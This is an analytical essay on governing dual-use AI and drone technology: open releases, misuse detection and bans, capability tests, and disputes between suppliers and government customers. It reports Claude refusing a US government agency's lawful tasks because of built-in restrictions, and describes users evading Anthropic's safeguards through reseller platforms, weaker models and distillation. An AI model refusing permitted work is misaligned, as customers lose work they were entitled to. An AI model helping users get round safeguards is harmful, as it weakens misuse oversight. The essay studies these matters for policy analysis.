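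Moonshot then made Kimi K3.1 Pro open-weight, so anyone can download its trained parameters. Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) dates this to 4 November. Moonshot can't stop people who download the model from training it further on the missing material, but the measure may still delay those who lack the money or knowledge to do that. It also makes the model less useful to honest testers who can't retrain it, because the model lacks the skills that material would have taught it.

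### The case for open release

Criminals ignore licences and entry requirements, so restrictions fall most heavily on people who obey them. A village council, a small charity or a volunteer who maintains free software may be unable to afford a commercial tool and have no chance of being invited to a programme like Glasswing. Cairn's hacker paid about 4 dollars to try each site. The shops' owners might have found the same holes for a similar price if they had run a similar tool first. Metasploit, a free collection of break-in tools, has helped defenders do this kind of work since 2003.

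Open code also lets outsiders find what its makers missed or hid. In 2024 an engineer traced slow logins to a backdoor in XZ Utils, a small program included in many versions of Linux, and could read the code to learn more. Righetti and Boulanin reasonably cite the same incident as a danger of openness, because the attacker had planted the backdoor by contributing to the project. But customers of a closed product would have had to rely on the company to investigate. Defenders can also study a published attack tool and learn to recognise its traffic. ARTEX is noisy, according to the FBI, so defenders have something to look for, but its speed leaves them little time.

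Supporters of openness can also point out that attackers have alternatives. When Autumn-27 withdrew ARTEX, Cairn, PentAGI and CyberStrikeAI were still available. ARTEX's documentation cited Cairn as a design reference, so its author was already building on a public tool. Capable criminal groups can also write their own. If one careful developer withholds a tool, the main effect may be that defenders get a worse one while attackers use someone else's. And a company that decides who may defend themselves with the best tools has a power over competitors and foreign governments that many people would not want it to have.

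These arguments are strongest for research, teaching materials and tools that find flaws without exploiting them, and weaker for a finished product that carries out a whole intrusion. A small council can run such a product as easily as a criminal can, but the council may have nobody to fix the flaws it finds, and the criminal needs only one of them. Some intrusions with ARTEX went from first targeting to privileged access in under three hours, but even a well-staffed organisation may take days to install a fix.

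### What one release adds

Much of this disagreement turns on the marginal question, which is how much a particular release adds to what attackers already have. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues proposed this comparison for open AI models in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024). A developer who applies it does not count all the attacks people might carry out with the tool, because many of them would happen anyway. In a simple form:

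$$\text{net harm} = (B_1 - B_0) - P$$

Here *B₁* is the number of breaches attackers would achieve with the release, *B₀* the number without it, and *P* the number defenders would prevent by using the tool.

Suppose attackers would breach 1,000 small firms next year with existing tools, and releasing the first AI tool of its kind would raise this to 1,300. If 5,000 firms tested themselves with the tool and each cut its chance of a breach from 4% to 2%, their testing would prevent 100 breaches, so the release would cause a net increase of 200. If several similar tools were already free, the release might add only 20 breaches instead of 300.

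But defenders can use the same alternatives. If firms can already test themselves with Cairn or PentAGI, a fifth tool may prevent only ten extra breaches, leaving a net harm of ten. So a developer who argues that a release changes little for attackers, because they have other tools, can't also claim that it will transform small firms' security. The developer could reply that some improvements help defenders more than attackers, such as clear repair instructions or a version that a non-expert can run safely. A developer who makes that argument should build those features before publishing.

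Small additions can also add up to a large one. Suppose five developers publish tools one after another, and each tool cuts the work of an intrusion by 20% compared with the one before. After the fifth, an intrusion takes 0.8⁵, or about 33%, of the original work. Each developer could truthfully say that its release changed little. It would therefore help to compare a new tool both with the latest alternative and with what attackers had a year or two earlier, although the second comparison doesn't show how much one developer's restraint would achieve.

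The American agencies' findings give a partial answer for the existing tools. CISA thinks they let attackers work faster and on a larger scale but do not change attackers' methods or the flaws they exploit. The increase in scale matters a great deal. A person who spent one working day on each of the 1,200 sites in the Cairn case would need nearly five years, while the hacker's agents took about three weeks. The FBI believes that ARTEX lets people with minimal technical skill run complex attacks. If so, some of them could not have done so without a tool of this kind, though a different one might have been enough.

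It is harder to say how much of this ARTEX itself contributed, as opposed to the language models it runs on. In the South Korean case, attackers used ARTEX to help take personal information on about 67,000 people from financial institutions, but no one can know whether they would have failed with Cairn. The size of the harm can also be unclear. The FBI states that a break-in at the backup service of the software company ConnectWise "enabled access" to more than 2,250 customers' systems. YAC News, citing Microsoft's findings, describes attempted sign-ins at that many accounts, which may not all have succeeded.

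A developer can get better evidence before release by running a trial on isolated practice networks, with one group of testers using existing free tools and another using the new tool. Both groups should include beginners, for the reason Trusilo and Danks gave for comparing novices with experts. If 2 of 20 beginners succeed with the existing tools and 12 of 20 with the new one, a full open release would probably give many more people the ability to attack. If the numbers are 10 and 11, there is little reason from the trial to hold the tool back, although groups this small could miss a moderate effect. The developer should repeat the trial when a much better language model appears, since the tool may then help attackers more.

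### What other fields do

Biologists have dealt with a similar problem for longer. The websites bioRxiv and medRxiv, where biologists and medical researchers post papers before formal review, screen submissions for material that could endanger public health. The researchers who reversed a drug-discovery model published their warning but withheld problematic details. Righetti and Boulanin recommend both practices to roboticists. They think that closing research indiscriminately would be "a very damaging response", and they want people who could be harmed by misuse to have a say in the decision.

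The comparison with nuclear and biological weapons has limits, as they acknowledge. Only a few well-equipped groups can produce such a weapon, and a published paper is just one of many things a group would need. Someone who downloads a finished hacking tool needs only a computer and an account with a language-model company. Withholding details therefore matters more for software, and it has to happen before publication.

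One lesson that does carry over is that developers can release different parts of a project in different ways. Suppose a small company has built an AI tester for online shops. It could publish the part that checks for common mistakes and explains how to fix them, for any shop to use. It could keep the part that carries out a break-in on its own servers and open it only to users who prove that they control the site. Shop owners would get most of the benefit free. Attackers would still have to build or find the rest, and fewer of them would end up with a complete tool than if the company had published everything.

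If the company can't tell how much the second part adds, it should begin with vetted access, because it can release the tool publicly later but can't undo a public release. It should also set a public date for reviewing the restriction, perhaps six months away, and admit small defenders in the meantime at a price they can afford. Otherwise a temporary restriction may become permanent just because it is profitable. If comparable tools are free by the review date, keeping this one closed will protect few people, and the company could publish it with the repair instructions included.

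## Detecting and stopping misuse after release

Unlike the developer of a published tool, a company that runs an AI model on its own servers receives every request, so it can look for misuse and close the accounts responsible. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) is the most detailed public account of this work. It covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including six connected with conventional weapons and five in biology. Few outsiders could have known about some of these projects, but Anthropic often found them only after Claude had helped.

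### From a flag to a ban

Detection often starts with a classifier, a program that scores requests and blocks or flags those that look dangerous. Investigators then examine the account, search for other accounts the same people control, and try to work out what the users want to achieve. If the company decides the users have broken its rules, it bans them. It may also warn other companies or the authorities, and it adjusts its safeguards to catch similar activity sooner.

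| Step | What the company can see | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Classifiers flag activity | Requests that resemble known dangerous work | Requests that look ordinary one at a time |
| Investigators link accounts | Shared networks, projects and working habits | Accounts with no visible connection |
| The company judges intent | Code, documents and stated purposes | Cover stories, and work done elsewhere |
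| It bans the users | Whether the known accounts have stopped | New accounts, and anything already built |
| It informs others | Its own evidence | What the same people do on other services |
| It updates its safeguards | Whether they now catch the old pattern | The next pattern |

Classifiers struggle most with harmful projects made up of ordinary steps. A self-described purchasing manager at a Moscow design bureau had Claude look for middlemen who could get European goods into Russia despite trade controls. Anthropic found this hard to detect because the requests, such as price enquiries and tender documents, seemed "individually mundane", and their purpose became clear only when someone read them together.

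Developers can make mistakes when linking accounts to users, because the two don't always match one to one. One person in Bangladesh used 29 accounts to produce fake political news. In one of the biology cases, a single account belonged to a reseller with more than a dozen unrelated customers. Criminals also steal access keys from honest companies and run attacks in their names, so a hasty ban can punish a company whose key was stolen.

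Other companies can fill some of the gaps by sharing tips. Anthropic found a campaign of fake grassroots posts in Kenya after OpenAI passed on a tip about activity on OpenAI's service. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that people may use different models at different stages of an operation, so each company may see only its own part.

Even a good classifier can raise far more flags than there are real cases, as gun-detection cameras do, because real cases are rare. Suppose a service has 10 million accounts, and people use 100 of them to work on weapons. The classifier flags 95 of these and 0.1% of the rest, or about 10,000 innocent accounts. Reviewing every flagged account for 20 minutes takes nearly 3,400 hours. If the reviewers confirm 90% of the real cases and wrongly confirm 1% of the innocent ones, the company bans about 86 weapons accounts and 100 innocent ones,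 so more than half of its bans are mistakes.

A wrongly banned user may lose months of work or a tool their business depends on. The company can reduce the damage by asking for proof of identity before banning anyone, as Anthropic's systems can when they detect signs of resale or use from an unsupported country. It can also hear appeals, which OpenAI promises to do in *Our commitment to community safety*. An appeal helps most if someone who wasn't involved in the ban reviews it and the user learns roughly what went wrong, though a detailed explanation would also help a weapons developer avoid the next ban.

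### Four projects and what the bans achieved

One of the weapons projects was defensive. A user in China used Claude to help write the specification for a system that aims and times a ship's defence against torpedoes. Claude also helped with a technical proposal of more than 200 pages and a comparison with American systems. Anthropic believes the user was connected with a Chinese manufacturer and wanted to win over the Chinese navy, but it could not identify the organisation.

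Such a system would defend a ship against torpedoes roughly as Phalanx does against missiles. It would protect the sailors on board, but also make their ship harder to stop if their own side had started the war. Anthropic did not have to weigh these effects, because it forbids weapons design and does not offer its service in China. A rule that ignores the weapon's purpose is easier to apply consistently, but a ban under that rule is weak evidence of how dangerous the project was.

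A small team of Russians, probably freelancers, designed software for a swarm of attack drones that could choose targets, including people, and detonate without human approval. They trained part of it on combat footage from Ukraine, tested the software in simulation and loaded some of the code onto circuit boards. They claimed to have funding from Russia's defence ministry and other state bodies, but Anthropic could not verify this.

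Anthropic linked nine accounts to the team, and eight of them had done only ordinary freelance work. A reviewer who looked at those eight separately would have had no reason to act. But if Anthropic had banned only the ninth, the team could have moved the project to another account. Banning all nine accounts makes sense if the links are right. But if each of the eight links had an independent 5% chance of being wrong, there would be about a one-in-three chance that at least one of those accounts belonged to an outsider.

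In northern Yemen, a group used Claude in place of human software engineers on three rocket and missile programmes, one of them for a ballistic missile with a planned range of more than 2,000 kilometres. Anthropic does not name the group, but Dustin Volz of The New York Times identifies it from the context as the Houthi militia (*Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*). Anthropic's safeguards blocked many of the group's requests, but not all. The group test-fired a guided rocket, apparently without success, and within hours asked Claude to work out why.

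It is remarkable that a software company could learn of a failed test this way, because governments and UN investigators usually have to piece together a weapons programme from recovered parts and public records. But the group had got as far as a launch before the ban, and it had already built simulation tools that work without Claude. Anthropic has no evidence that the group fielded a working weapon. The ban cannot fully explain this, since the rocket appears to have failed while the group still had access.

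Banning a subscriber in Mali achieved even less. The subscriber, probably an independent consultant in Bamako, used Claude to do most of the engineering on Lakana 360, a surveillance platform for the state intelligence service to monitor about 25 million SIM cards on all three national mobile networks. The platform can produce a dossier on any phone number without a court order, which Malian law requires for some records. Anthropic cites Human Rights Watch and the US State Department, which have documented Malian security services detaining and abducting opposition figures and journalists.

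The intelligence service runs the platform and its language models on its own computers, so closing the consultant's account ended Claude's help with the design but did not affect the finished product. Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* (2026) discusses the case alongside others from China and Iran and argues that more powerful models make it easier for governments to spy on dissidents and journalists. In Mali, one person with a subscription did work that would normally take an engineering team.

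Bans are more effective against people who need the model every day. A Chinese studio ran more than 20 dating apps and secretly used Claude to play some of the people users met. Over two weeks in April 2026, more than 4,700 of these characters talked to at least 25,000 users. A ban stops the characters from replying, at least until the studio opens new accounts or switches to another model. Early detection helps most with design work, because a user who is banned later keeps the finished design.

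### How much the cases can tell outsiders

Anthropic chose these cases because they were notable or new, so they are not a sample of ordinary misuse. The company also made the attributions itself, with varying confidence. It has high confidence that two groups of accounts belonged to Iranian security bodies, but low confidence that a user who tried to recruit informants among Uyghurs in Syria was a contractor for Chinese state security. Outsiders can check some of the published traces but can't see the account records behind them.

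Anthropic also gives no overall rate of misuse. The six weapons cases could be nearly all that occurred or a small fraction, and readers can't tell whether misuse is becoming more common or Anthropic is getting better at finding it. The company has some interest in presenting itself as vigilant, but it admits that its safeguards failed in several cases, which it could have left out.

A company can estimate how much it misses by comparing two ways of finding misuse. Suppose its own searches find 60 operations in a year. Tips from outsiders point to 20, and the company had already found 12 of those. Its searches therefore caught 12 of 20, or 60%. If they caught the same share of all operations, there were about 100:

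$$N \approx \frac{60 \times 20}{12} = 100$$

The true number of misusers is probably higher, because searches and tips both tend to find careless people. A company could also pay testers to imitate misuse and count how many of them it catches, just as police can test a school's cameras by carrying unloaded guns past them.

### The simulated drone tests

On the day it published the threat report, Anthropic also released *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026). In one of the paper's tests, an AI model has to write software that steers a small simulated drone into a vehicle. The drone starts in the air a few hundred metres away, and the test marks the vehicle in the first camera image. The model gets 12 launches per trial and can change its code after each one, based on what happened.

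Anthropic ran five trials in each of nine settings, with 540 launches per model. The easiest setting had a brightly coloured parked car. In the harder ones, the vehicle moved, blended into the background, drove among decoys or tried to escape.

| Model | Parked, easy to see | Moving at road speed | All nine settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 80% | 47% | 20% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 70% | 20% | 13% |
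| Claude Mythos 5 | 53% | 17% | 10% |
| Kimi K3 | 15% | 1.6% | 1.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5% | 0% | 0.7% |

Opus 5 hit the vehicle about 108 times, and Kimi K3, an open-weight model from Moonshot, hit it about nine times. Dull paint alone reduced Opus 5's hit rate to 8% and every other model's to zero. In the hardest settings, nearly every launch missed.

The launches within a trial are not independent, because each version of the code builds on the last. With only five trials per setting, Opus 5's lead over Mythos Preview on the parked car could be due to chance, but its overall lead over Kimi K3 is too large to be explained that way. Opus 5's lead over Kimi K3 also varies by task. When the drone dropped payloads on a stationary target, Kimi K3's typical miss was under five metres on 83% of flights, while Opus 5 succeeded almost every time. Moonshot has since released Kimi K3.1 Pro, so the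 gap may have changed.

A simulation can't show whether a real drone would behave as the software expects, or whether a group could get the parts and make them work together. The Yemeni group had hardware and experience, and its rocket still appears to have failed. The simulated scenery is also much simpler than a real road. In other ways the test is harder than real life, since some real drones have better cameras and the models had no internet access or human partner. Anthropic therefore regards the results as a floor. That seems fair for the software a person and a model could write together, but the 20% result in the simulator can't be used to calculate a hit rate on a battlefield.

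The study doesn't measure how much a model adds to what a weapons engineer could do alone, which would require a comparison group without AI. It is better evidence that models are improving at this work, because stronger models passed tests that weaker ones failed. In an interview carried in Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026), Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, similarly said that models a year earlier would not have been as good at improving drone or missile software.

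Other tests in the study are more relevant to surveillance. In one, models had to work out which social media accounts belonged to the same invented person. A human analyst would need about two and a half hours just to read a typical set of posts, while Mythos Preview finished its full assessment in about 11 minutes. An AI model wrote the posts, and they were not fully realistic. But if models are anywhere near as fast with real posts, a government would no longer need a large staff to monitor many people.

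### Biology research with an unclear purpose

In May 2026 Anthropic's biology classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The scientists wanted to make chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus that can cause months of pain, spread more easily and evade immunity. Gain-of-function research like this, which gives an organism new or stronger properties, can lead to better vaccines or to a more dangerous virus. The investigators were particularly concerned because the scientists planned to work at a military research institute. Klein told Volz that the company did not know whether anyone meant to turn the virus into a weapon.

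Anthropic banned the accounts anyway. Andrew Weber, a former Pentagon official who read the report before publication, called the biology cases examples of "state-sponsored biological weapons developers" using advanced AI. Anthropic claims less, describing the people as working scientists without asserting that they intended harm.

The ban did not stop the chikungunya research. The scientists had reached Claude through a platform that served dozens of researchers, and its operator regained access to Claude within days. The platform also sent more permissive models the requests that Claude would refuse. Claude later helped edit the project's results.

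Anthropic's classifiers blocked a researcher from using its stronger models to study how bird flu adapts to mammals, so the researcher used two of its weakest, which Anthropic believes provided mostly clerical help. In the other three cases, on poxviruses, venoms and toxins, the classifiers allowed most of the work. Anthropic had designed them mainly to keep novices away from known biological weapons, and these users were experts whose research could lead to medicines.

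In all five cases, people had got around Anthropic's restrictions on where its models are available. The company gave this as the reason for the bans in the venom and toxin cases, so it did not have to prove anything about the research. The case would be harder if a scientist with the same project were in a supported country, because that reason would not apply.

The break-even rule for gun alarms can also help a developer decide whether to ban a suspected weapons programme. Suppose a wrongful ban costs €1 million in lost research, and helping a weapons programme adds a one-in-10,000 chance of an outbreak that kills a million people. At €3 million per death, the expected cost of failing to ban a weapons programme is €300 million, so a ban is worthwhile if the chance that the research is for a weapon exceeds about 0.3%. But if the programme can get nearly the same help elsewhere, the ban might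 prevent only a hundredth of that harm, which would raise the break-even chance to 25%.

Honest researchers can also switch models, which makes a wrongful ban less harmful, although their university may not allow them to use an unapproved service. These figures are invented, and the chance of an outbreak is especially hard to guess, but they suggest that a company should consider how much harm its ban will prevent as well as how bad the worst outcome would be.

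Anthropic's caution seems justified for research that could make a virus spread more easily, because an epidemic would do far more harm than a delayed grant application. It is harder to justify for toxins, which do not spread from person to person and have established medical uses, such as botulinum toxin for migraines. A ban on everyone from a suspect institution would also stop much harmless work. When Anthropic searched 30 days of activity associated with institutions in adversarial states, it found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. The company concludes that it can safely offer its most advanced biology skills only to trusted users, though vetting disadvantages people who can't prove their purpose.

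### The privacy cost of looking

A company that wants to connect requests made weeks apart has to keep people's conversations and sometimes have staff read them. Nearly all of those people are doing nothing wrong, and some will have asked about an illness, a divorce or their employer. The chikungunya platform accessed Claude through a service that stores no conversations, and Anthropic now argues that advanced biology models need at least some data retention. But a hospital or law firm may have good reasons to want a service that doesn't store its conversations.

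The threat report gives some idea of how much a company can see. Anthropic accuses DeepSeek and Moonshot of secretly forwarding some of their customers' requests to Claude. These customers had not chosen to share anything with Anthropic, but its investigators found live passwords for a Russian government database in the requests, and a user's analysis of camera footage that tracked one person in Chengdu.

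Governments can also ask a company for users' old conversations, but can obtain them only if the company has kept them. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page reports 146 government requests for the content of users' data in the first half of 2026, up from 75 in the previous half-year, when OpenAI disclosed data in response to 62. Requests for other information, such as account details, rose from 224 to 620. The service may have had more users, and the numbers are small for such a widely used product.

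Monitoring is easiest to justify when the possible harm is severe and the company reads few conversations to find it. An automatic classifier that sends one conversation in 1,000 to a human reviewer intrudes much less than staff who browse freely. The company can also delete unflagged conversations after a fixed period, though this would make misuse that develops slowly harder to detect.

### OpenAI's reports and the decision to call the police

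OpenAI has published more about deception than about weapons. The case studies in its *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) cover scams, covert influence and the targeting of individuals, but not weapons or biology. *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (August 2026) describes how an investigation of AI-written posts uncovered a much larger operation around a supposed expert community in Israel. The operation seems to have reached few people. *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* (October 2026) describes a Russian case and an Iranian one.

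These reports do not show that weapons developers avoid ChatGPT. OpenAI may have looked less hard for them, found them and not published the cases, or had fewer of them. In October 2025, OpenAI said most bad actors were using AI to speed up old methods rather than to gain new abilities, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Bans Accounts Tied To China, Russia, North Korea*. Anthropic's weapons cases only partly contradict this, because the developers already had hardware, knew how to use it, and used Claude for software work. But for a group with too few programmers, faster programming may determine whether a project is possible.

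In June 2025, OpenAI banned an account for activity related to gun violence but did not tell the police. In February 2026, the account's user killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, six of them at a school. *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (Tech Times UK, 2026) reports that the province is now suing the company for failing to warn the police. OpenAI says the conversations justified a ban but did not meet its higher internal standard for a police report, according to *오픈AI의 총기폭력 계정 정지, 신고는 안 했는데⋯* (정, 2026). Nobody has yet established that a report would have prevented the attack.

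정, a lawyer, describes a dilemma for companies that monitor users' conversations. If they stay silent about a threat, victims may accuse them of negligence, and if they hand over conversations, users may accuse them of breaking privacy law. A company that looks for danger might bear more liability than one that never looks. 정 recommends that companies settle in advance who decides whether to hand over conversations and how to judge whether a threat is specific, names a target and is imminent. 정 also recommends keeping a record that nobody can alter.

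OpenAI made more than 200 police referrals in the third quarter of 2026 but gave no baseline for comparison, according to Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*. The figure would be easier to interpret if the company also said how many conversations its staff had reviewed and how often the police found a real danger. It could publish both numbers in the Community Safety Report it plans for 2027, described by Constantin (2026) in *ChatGPT teen safety*.

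### Models and machines that leave the company

Once someone has downloaded an open-weight model, its developer has no account to flag or close and would not hear about a failed rocket test. A cloud company that hosts the model can monitor its own customers, but they can move the model elsewhere. Anthropic could see only part of what some of the users in its report were doing. One of them, a Chinese researcher, built software for attacking air defences, with Taiwan as the default scenario, and connected it to a privately run model while also using Claude.

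Skills can also pass from a monitored model to an unmonitored one through distillation, in which a developer trains one model on another's answers. Anthropic accuses Alibaba of collecting more than 151 million exchanges with Claude between May and July 2026 and using them without permission to train its Qwen models. A model trained this way can acquire some of Claude's skills without its safeguards. If its developer then publishes the weights, Anthropic can't monitor what people do with those skills. Kimi K3's 1.6% in the guidance test suggests that open-weight models were still poor at that task in September, but Anthropic expects the gap to close.

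Hardware is just as hard to track after a sale. Most guns and radars send no data back to the manufacturer. A connected product could, but an army is unlikely to let a foreign company see where its equipment is, and a thief may be able to cut the connection. Requiring a login before take-off lets the guard drone's maker ground a stolen unit, but it would not show whether the drone was following an intruder or a striking worker. To learn that, the company would need the drone's location or video, and it would then hold a record of everyone who passed the depot.

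## Holding lawful customers to the agreed use

The manager who filmed striking workers with the guard drone was a paying customer, so the drone's maker had more leverage over him than an AI company has over a hostile stranger. But a lawful customer may need the protection it paid for, and may be a government with the power to punish its supplier. Between 2022 and 2026, DJI, Microsoft and Anthropic each tried to limit what such customers did, and each had a different kind of control over its product.

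### AeroScope in Ukraine

DJI introduced AeroScope in 2017 for airports, prisons, police forces and others who worry about drones overhead. Each DJI drone broadcasts its serial number, position, height and speed, along with its pilot's position. AeroScope receives this signal, and DJI advertised a range of up to 50 kilometres for the larger version in good conditions. An airport can use the pilot's position to send a guard to talk to them, but an artillery crew can also use it to target them.

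In March 2022, three weeks into Russia's full-scale invasion, Ukraine's deputy prime minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, wrote in an open letter to DJI that Russian forces were using AeroScope equipment they had taken from Syria, and asked the company to block the products Russia was using. Ukrainian drone volunteers said that Russians had used AeroScope to locate pilots and then shelled them. These were wartime claims by one side, and there is no public count of pilots located this way, but the device could certainly do what the Ukrainians described.

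DJI replied that it made its products for civilians and could not switch off individual drones. It offered to put a geofence over all of Ukraine if the Ukrainian government formally asked. The geofence would have grounded Ukraine's own DJI drones and missed any Russian drone whose owner did not install the update. AeroScope would still have found the pilots of any DJI drones still flying, because owners could not turn off the broadcasts it picked up.

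On 26 April 2022 DJI suspended its business in Russia and Ukraine while it reviewed its legal obligations. It told Reuters that it wanted to help ensure that nobody used its drones in combat. The suspension did not affect AeroScope receivers that the Russians already had, and both armies kept getting DJI drones through other countries. A skilled engineer could also build a substitute for an AeroScope receiver, because the drones' signal was not encrypted. DJI had told the technology site The Verge that it was, but admitted that April that it was not.

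DJI would have had more influence years earlier, when it could still have encrypted the pilot's position or let owners hide it in an emergency. Either change would have made AeroScope somewhat less useful to airports if careless pilots hid their positions too. Regulators in the United States and Europe now require most drones to broadcast similar information, so manufacturers have less freedom to do either.

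### Microsoft and an Israeli military unit

On 6 August 2025 The Guardian, working with +972 Magazine and Local Call, reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was storing recordings of millions of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud service, Azure. Microsoft hired a law firm to investigate. On 25 September its president, Brad Smith, told employees that Microsoft had disabled some cloud storage and AI services used by a unit of Israel's defence ministry. Smith said the company does not provide technology for mass surveillance of civilians in any country, and that its cybersecurity work for Israel would continue.

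Microsoft had promised customers not to read their data, so its investigators examined only its own business records, such as accounts, internal documents and messages, and not the recordings. The records showed that the ministry was using AI services and storage in the Netherlands, which supported parts of The Guardian's account. Smith thanked the newspaper, whose sources had information that Microsoft could not access. Microsoft had also said in May that it could not see what customers did with its software on their own servers, or what the Israeli military did on other companies' clouds.

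The accounts alone could not have proved surveillance, because the storage bill would look the same whether the data was phone calls or video. The Guardian put the stored data at about 11,500 terabytes, enough for some 200 million hours of phone calls or, at five gigabytes an hour, about 2.3 million hours of video.

Microsoft could act more effectively than DJI because the service ran on Microsoft's own machines. But 50 days passed between the first report and the suspension. According to The Guardian, the unit moved the data out of the Netherlands within days of that report and planned to put it on Amazon's cloud. There is little reason to think that the surveillance stopped when Microsoft ended its part in it.

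### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic's dispute with the US defence department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, began before anyone had accused the department of breaking the terms. Most of the history is undisputed, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). American intelligence and defence agencies had used Claude since 2024 under terms that were looser than the commercial ones. These terms allowed uses such as offensive cyber operations but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. While they were in force, the department gave Anthropic a top-secret clearance after 18 months of vetting and, in July 2025, signed an agreement with it worth up to 200 million dollars.

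That autumn the department asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous weapons. In January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in all the department's AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, the department would either declare the company a supply-chain risk, treating it as a danger to national security, or treat it as essential to national security and invoke the Defense Production Act, a law that would let the government compel Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions.

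Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly refused on 26 February. He accepted that the department, "not private companies, makes military decisions", but said some uses were beyond what the technology could do safely. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, with six months for the military to phase them out. Hegseth accused the company of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". He also barred anyone who does business with the military from doing business with Anthropic, even on unrelated work.

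The two sides nevertheless kept negotiating. On 2 March Emil Michael, the under secretary handling the talks, signed a memo that called Anthropic an "unacceptable national security threat". Two days later he e-mailed Amodei about the latest draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

### Two courts, two laws

On 9 March Anthropic sued in two courts, because the department had relied on two laws. Judge Rita Lin, in California, blocked the measures that month and ruled for the company on most of its claims on 27 August. She found that the government had violated Anthropic's right to free speech by punishing it for public criticism, and had given it no chance to respond beforehand. She also found that the label did not meet the terms of the first law, Section 3252, which defines a supply-chain risk as the risk that "an adversary may sabotage" or otherwise subvert a system. Lin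 read this as covering secret tampering, not open insistence on a contract term.

Michael had warned that Anthropic might shut Claude off or alter it in the middle of an operation. Anthropic showed that it could not see the department's prompts, and could not change or stop a model once the department had installed it. The ban on the two uses was "purely contractual". The government then argued that the company might instead tamper with a future version. Lin answered that many software suppliers could do that, and that the department and its contractors test each new model before using it.

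The government won the other case, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). On 25 September the U.S. Court of Appeals for the District of Columbia Circuit upheld the department's decision to exclude Claude under the second law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act. Its wider definition covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product to disrupt its use. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude, that these had stopped government users' tasks more than once, and that a disagreement over a military operation abroad had left the department unsure whether Claude would work when needed. The majority rejected the free-speech claim because it concluded that the department had acted on the company's refusal of a contract term, not on its opinions.

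Lin had taken a milder view of what seem to be some of the same events. Claude had refused requests from a public health agency because the agency was using the commercial version, and Anthropic had helped to resolve the problem. An Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use in the operation when talking to another supplier, but the company did nothing to stop it, and Amodei told the department that Anthropic had no objection.

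Both descriptions of Claude can be accurate. No software on the department's systems enforced the two prohibitions, but Anthropic's training influences which tasks the model will perform. The appeal ruling should worry developers who build limits into their products, because it lets the department treat such limits as a security risk. A supplier can reduce that danger by listing every built-in restriction before the sale and letting the customer test for others.

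The second case may not be over. According to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented on whether Anthropic met the law's definition, and on 13 October the company asked the full court to rehear the case. *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision* (Vincent, 2026) reports that 17 former officials from both parties supported the request, warning that the ruling would "threaten all defense contractors". The request was still pending on 20 November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks the full court will probably grant it, because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the government in three major cases since 2018.

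For now, the department can keep Claude out of its own supply chain, including its contractors' work for it. Lin's ruling still blocks the wider ban on contractors and the order to other agencies. In September the department was preparing to move all its classified AI work off Anthropic's models by October, according to *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026).

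### Who should decide on lawful uses

The government has a stronger case than its social media posts suggested. Voters can remove a president and legislators can rewrite surveillance law, but the public can't vote out the head of a software company. The department already has its own rules, such as Directive 3000.09 on autonomous weapons. If every supplier added more, a commander might have to check a dozen contracts before acting. Michael said Anthropic had proposed in December that the department call the company in real time if it needed an exception, which would not work during a missile attack.

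A supplier's principles may also hinder people defending themselves. In 2022 Elon Musk declined a Ukrainian request to extend his company's Starlink satellite internet service to Crimea for an attack on the Russian fleet. People disagreed about whether this was prudent or helped an invader, but either way a businessman made the decision for a country at war.

Suppliers can answer that they know what their products can't do. Amodei told the department that the proposed limits came from understanding the models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes". A helicopter manufacturer can set a maximum load without taking command of an air force. Patriot's makers, by contrast, supplied an automatic mode that didn't suit its surroundings, and the Army used it anyway. A lawful use can still exceed what the product can do reliably. A supplier's staff may also be personally liable under humanitarian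 law if they knowingly help with an unlawful attack.

This argument supports Anthropic's limit on autonomous weapons better than its limit on surveillance. The reason for the first limit would weaken if Claude became reliable enough to choose targets, but many people would worry more about surveillance if Claude became better at sorting through Americans' messages. Anthropic did raise one reliability problem with surveillance, that Claude might collect more about Americans than its user intended, but it mainly argued that the law had not anticipated what AI makes possible. Legislators have a better claim than a company to decide how the law should respond, though a company may reasonably decline to take part until they do.

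The timing of a refusal also matters. Hegseth told Anthropic that the department had many other vendors who had never raised such concerns. If so, a refusal before the sale does the government little harm and is hardly a veto. Anthropic's lawyer argued in May that the government need not buy the model if it doesn't meet its needs, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). Lin agreed that the department could choose another supplier. But the department gave itself 180 days to remove Claude, so a sudden withdrawal could have left its forces without a tool they relied on. A supplier that wants the right to refuse should therefore state its limits before signing and promise notice before withdrawing. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the department switch.

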